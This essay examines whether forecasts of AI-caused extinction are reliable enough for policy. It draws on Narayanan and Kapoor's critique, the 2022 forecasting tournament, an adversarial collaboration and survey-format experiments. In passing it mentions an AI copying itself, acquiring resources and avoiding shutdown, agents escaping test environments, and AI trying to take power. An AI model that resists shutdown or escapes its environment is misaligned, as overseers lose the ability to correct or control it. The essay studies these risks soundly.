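Some critics think nobody should give governments a probability that AI will end humanity. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years, anyone would ask for their evidence. They think people often forget to ask when the forecast is about AI, because probabilities usually come from a sound method, so even a guess seems authoritative when it is stated as one.

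They object to using these numbers in public policy, but not to researchers making such forecasts or companies using them. A government that restricts the open release of AI models burdens people who may doubt the danger, so it owes them more of an explanation than a forecaster's hunch.

### The case against giving a number

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecaster can argue from past cases, from a theory or from her own judgement. They reject past cases because they think none is similar enough to extinction from AI.

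A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers, for example, can estimate how often catastrophic asteroid impacts occur because they have observed thousands of small ones and understand how frequency falls with size. Nobody has a comparable model of AI. Some researchers have estimated when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but even if they are right about the date, that would not settle whether people would lose control of it.

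That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They think a forecaster's good record in other fields doesn't help much, just as we wouldn't believe a prediction of an alien landing because the person making it was excellent at predicting elections.

They also argue that a track record cannot reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster had the better score.

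The figure of a trillion questions depends on an unhelpful test, in which the two forecasters answer different questions with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If both answered the same questions, and all the true probabilities lay between 0 and 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough. That would be a lot of work, but researchers could do it. The alien problem would remain, because someone who forecasts lightning deaths well may know nothing about AI.

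Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so they expect unsure forecasters to choose the high end of their range. But suppose a forecaster thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. She gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 5%, which is also the right probability given her beliefs. The rule rewards her for taking the higher possibility seriously, but reporting more than about 5% would lower her expected score.

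Nuclear forecasts can be just as scattered. In 2024 Kwong and colleagues held three one-day workshops where 36 nuclear specialists, regional experts and skilled forecasters estimated how imaginary crises in 2029 would escalate. Each crisis began with 25 deaths, and participants estimated the chance of moving from each level of violence to the next, ending with a nuclear attack on an American state. For one crisis with China, their estimates of the chance of such an attack ranged from about 1 in 11 to about 1 in 10²¹, a difference of a factor of about 10²⁰.

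Some of this spread comes from multiplying the probabilities of several steps. Someone who gives each of five steps a 10% chance gets an overall chance of one in 100,000, while someone who gives each step 1% gets one in ten billion. But participants also disagreed about how a war would escalate. On average, their numbers implied a 70–75% chance that an attack on an American state would come by one particular route, although they had stressed in discussion how hard escalation was to predict. For every crisis, they chose between them at least five routes as the most likely.

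Kwong and colleagues still think abandoning forecasting would be a mistake. They argue that the experts would have disagreed just as much without the numbers, but fewer people would have noticed. The estimates also showed some agreement. In all three workshops, they implied a 40–45% chance that if an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, it would do so before 100 people had died. That is a reason to work on preventing early alerts. These are good reasons to ask for probabilities, but they don't make the estimates of all-out war any more usable.

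### Why decisions imply a probability anyway

The usual reply to the critics is that a government can't avoid estimating the risk, because doing nothing also implies an estimate. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. The measure is worth its price if that chance is above 0.02%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower, even if no official has written down a figure.

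Officials sometimes reason with explicit probabilities. In early 2025 Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, explained why the United States had hesitated to give Ukraine long-range weapons. Kwong and colleagues report that he called even a rise from 5% to 15% in the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons extremely serious. Researchers need such estimates too. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), by Matt Clancy, weighs the benefits of scientific progress against the danger that it will help someone start a pandemic, which requires a numerical estimate of that danger.

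In the safety-measure example, the government only has to know whether the chance is above or below 0.02%. One sceptic who took part in a later study of AI risk saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity. People with very different estimates can therefore support the same measure.

This reply shows that some estimate is unavoidable, but not that anyone's estimate is good. The calculation can't settle the matter when informed people's estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, as they easily could if they differ by a factor of a million. The reply also doesn't meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for an explanation, which Ezra Karger, an economist and research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, partly shares. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*,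 he says that officials find it much easier to rely on analysts who can describe the mechanisms behind a decision than on an unexplained number from a crowd.

### The 2022 tournament

Karger and his colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out what informed people believed and whether argument could change it. Between June and October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast nuclear, biological and AI risks, along with dozens of shorter-range questions. The tournament had four stages:

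1. Participants made their own forecasts in private.
2. They joined teams of people like themselves, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, whose members debated and revised again.
4. Each team looked at the forecasts of other teams and made final changes.

Because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, they rewarded participants on long-range questions for predicting what the others would say, and gave prizes for explanations that teammates found useful. The first reward encourages participants to seek the truth only if that is also the best way to guess other people's answers, which is doubtful when there is so little evidence.

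The table gives the median estimates for 2100. A catastrophe means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left. In all but the last two rows, the experts specialize in that row's field.

| Cause | Catastrophe: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Extinction: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
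| Natural pathogens | 0.85% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| AI | 12% | 2% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Asteroids and other non-human causes | – | – | 0.004% | about 0.004% |
| Any cause | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |

Even by the experts' median forecasts, each of these catastrophes is a tail risk this century. Experts ranked AI as the most likely cause of both catastrophe and extinction. Superforecasters considered nuclear weapons twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

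Forecasters within each group disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The experts' 3% is the median of a group whose members differ as much as the two groups' medians do.

The experts were not a representative sample of their fields either. According to figures quoted in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many in that movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, already consider AI a grave danger. One commenter notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspects that those who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas.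 If these figures are right, the medians may overstate how worried a typical specialist was in 2022.

### Whether disagreement grows as the record thins

In the table, experts and superforecasters seem to disagree more about risks with less history to go on. They nearly agree about asteroids and about a natural pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. Their estimates of catastrophe differ by a factor of two for nuclear weapons, nearly four for engineered pathogens and six for AI. Karger drew a similar lesson from the agreement about non-human causes. If experts simply exaggerated every small risk, their estimate for those causes would have been higher too.

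The result for natural pandemics is weaker support than it looks. Only seven biology experts completed the final survey that produced it, so one or two different answers could have moved the median noticeably. The tournament also asked about a natural pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity, an outcome with more historical cases. If a thicker record produced agreement, the groups should have been closer on that question. They were further apart, with the experts at 8.14% and the superforecasters at 3.63%, as Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

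Participants started from roughly the same historical rate. Most teams settled on 0.3–0.35% a year, which implies a 20–24% chance by 2100. The experts then lowered that estimate by nearly two-thirds and the superforecasters by about five-sixths, because of vaccines, antibiotics and better surveillance. They disagreed about how much modern medicine had reduced the danger, which they could not determine by counting past plagues.

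The close match at the higher threshold may even be partly a coincidence. On the experts' medians, about one in ten of the natural pandemics that kill 1% of humanity would go on to kill 10%. On the superforecasters' medians, more than one in four would. The experts' ratio matches Steinhardt's curve for past catastrophes. Superforecasters thought that a very bad pandemic was less likely, but that once one began it was more likely to become enormous, and the two differences nearly cancelled out. (The comparison is rough, because the two thresholds appeared in separate surveys that different numbers of people answered.)

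The extinction forecasts also fit the pattern poorly. Neither AI nor an engineered pathogen has ever come close to wiping out humanity, so forecasters have no precedent for either. But the groups' median forecasts differ by a factor of 100 for engineered pathogens and only about eight for AI.

General outlook probably explains some of the differences between forecasters' estimates that the historical record can't. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pathogens, though these dangers have little in common physically. Someone who thinks civilisation is fragile will worry about all three. A historical record limits the influence of outlook only when people can apply it with little adjustment, as they can with asteroids. With pandemics they have to judge how medicine has changed the risk, and with AI they rely almost entirely on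 outlook and argument.

### Why months of argument changed so little

The groups still disagreed after debating. During the tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. This halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger told 80,000 Hours that he would not put much weight on even this change, since other things were happening at the time.

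He followed the debates as they happened. Some people changed their forecasts after a teammate pointed out a fact they had missed. In other debates, neither side persuaded the other. For example, an expert would cite the estimates in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the lack of movement puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, with little fear of soon being proved wrong. Two findings favour the second explanation. The participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones, which would soon be tested. They also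 overestimated how worried other participants were. This is evidence of bias among the most worried, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after several more years of progress would also give ordinary short-range forecasts and alarming long-range ones.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive format, an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to discover why. It recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, wrote and argued on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

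The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap doesn't show how common either opinion is. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding can't be the main reason the gap persisted. Of six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4, so they had changed their minds about how society would respond to the risk rather than about the technology.

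Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived, and was more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps. Eight weeks of discussion did little to resolve these disagreements, which are much the same as those that divide Narayanan and Kapoor from Yudkowsky and Soares.

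Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants' forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

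The expected change is so small partly because the sceptics thought such a finding had only about a 1% chance. They would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if it came, but lower it only to about 0.09% if it didn't. The average of 5% is therefore compatible with a large change in the unlikely case. Sceptics generally said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would move them more than theory. The escapes of AI agents from test environments in 2026 are demonstrations of roughly this kind, though METR's finding would require more than an escape.

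### Agreement over a thousand years

The same two groups' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including extinction, a halving of the population through misaligned AI, and a collapse in people's well-being. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%.

Part of this agreement comes from changing the question, which here also counts a future in which billions of people are alive but miserable. Such a future would not count as an existential catastrophe by 2100. The groups also differed on timing. The concerned group's median forecast was that AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median was 2450.

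If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, it would come to about 2.7% by 2100, more than twenty times their 0.12% for an existential catastrophe. So they must expect most of the danger to come after this century, or most of the harm to fall short of extinction and permanent collapse, or both.

The sceptics were not confident that people would manage powerful AI well, and many called their own estimates worryingly high. Someone who expects society to have four more centuries to prepare can share much of the pessimists' unease but reject their forecast for the coming decades. But estimates for the year 3000 are even harder to check than those for 2100, so agreement on the longer-range estimates is weak evidence that either group is right.

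### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall, and that both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

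Simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Their success offers little reassurance about catastrophes, since a forecaster who always predicts no change will have an excellent record until a catastrophe happens.

AI progress surprised both groups, and surprised superforecasters more. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

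| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These four tests are closer to a single test, because they all depended on how quickly language models improved, and someone who misjudged that would have missed all four. Multiplying the probabilities gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this is valid only if the tests are independent.

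The experts' advantage on AI may also come partly from optimism about technology in general, rather than from understanding AI. They were also more optimistic than superforecasters about green technology, and there their forecasts were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters said $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

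People can forecast more accurately over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%. The best AI result was 40.7%. Most of the other forecasts were fairly close, though the one for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low. Events have continued to happen sooner than longer-range forecasts predicted, most recently with the proofs of VP ≠ VNP.

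### Why skill at predicting progress may not carry over to risk

The experts were closer on AI progress, but the tournament's data don't support the conclusion that they are also closer on AI risk. Participants with good short-range records gave much the same long-range estimates as participants with poor ones, for AI and for the other dangers, and the correlations were all close to zero.

One reason is that a forecast of AI catastrophe has at least two parts, the chance that very capable AI arrives and the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Test scores are mostly evidence about the first. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration agreed on that part, with the concerned group giving an 88% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks, and the sceptics 90%. If a catastrophe requires such AI, the groups' medians imply that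 the chance of catastrophe once it exists is 23% for the concerned group and about 0.13% for the sceptics. Being certain that such AI was coming would therefore barely raise the sceptics' overall estimate, which was 0.12%.

Faster progress could still matter because it would leave people less time to prepare, which is why the June 2026 panel considered it more dangerous. A sceptic who once expected several centuries of preparation and now expects a few decades should therefore worry more. How much more depends on her view of alignment and institutions, and she can learn little about either from benchmark scores. Kokotajlo, for example, predicted the technology far better than its social effects.

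Timing is also a problem. Karger notes that an exponential curve looks nearly flat in its early years. Similarly, people who disagree completely about 2100 may make similar forecasts for 2025, as they did on many of the tournament's questions. When they do, the short-range results can't show who is right about 2100.

More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Experts put the chance at 9% and superforecasters at 1%. Even that result would test a forecast about capability rather than catastrophe. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such contests are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and it is hard to find short-range events that reveal the long-range outcome.

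### How the question changes the answer

The way researchers ask for a small probability can change the answer more than any argument does. Alongside the tournament, Karger and his colleagues surveyed several hundred members of the public online. The respondents' median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between those of the superforecasters and the experts, and Karger at first wondered whether he had needed the specialists.

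The researchers then asked the same people again, this time showing them a list of eight or ten events with known probabilities, some of them very rare. The median estimate for extinction from any cause fell to one in 15 million. The median for extinction from AI fell to one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower than before, even though nobody had told them anything new about AI.

Many people seem to have meant "very unlikely" both times and looked for a number to match. A probability of 1% or 2% feels very small to someone thinking in percentages, but after reading about one-in-a-million events, she needs a number like one in 30 million to express the same thing. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest number still on it. Karger sees something similar in a podcast interview with Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade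 Commission, who said she had to be an optimist about AI and human extinction and put the probability at about 15%.

The lower answers are not necessarily better. Experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction by 2100 from asteroids and other non-human causes alone at roughly one in 25,000. The total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so if that estimate is close to right, one in 15 million is about 600 times too low. The list of rare events may have corrected one distortion in the answers but introduced another.

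The researchers had not repeated the experiment with the tournament's own participants when Karger described it, so nobody knows how far the effect extends to them. Their answers give some reason to expect a smaller effect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's results on nuclear extinction, the public's median was 1% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100, as if people had few numbers below 1% to choose from. The superforecasters gave 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.074%, so they were at least distinguishing between very small risks, although that doesn't show that their estimates were accurate.

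If the effect were only a thousandth as strong among AI experts as among the public, it would still change their estimates by a factor of 600, turning 3% into 0.005%. The choice of format would then matter more than the difference between the experts and the superforecasters. A factor of two, by contrast, would hardly matter for most decisions. Until somebody runs the experiment, readers should be wary of treating a survey figure of 1% or 2% as a measurement, especially when the respondents had little practice with small probabilities.

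Researchers can measure this kind of error without waiting for a catastrophe. Karger and his colleagues have begun asking people about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from bee stings, in different formats to see which produces the most accurate answers. Early results suggested that some formats work better than others. Asking forecasters a thousand such questions could also reveal which of them routinely overestimate small risks, a fault that Narayanan and Kapoor consider undetectable. The results would help forecasters put numbers on AI risk, but someone perfectly calibrated on bee stings may still be wrong about whether an AI system will try to take power.
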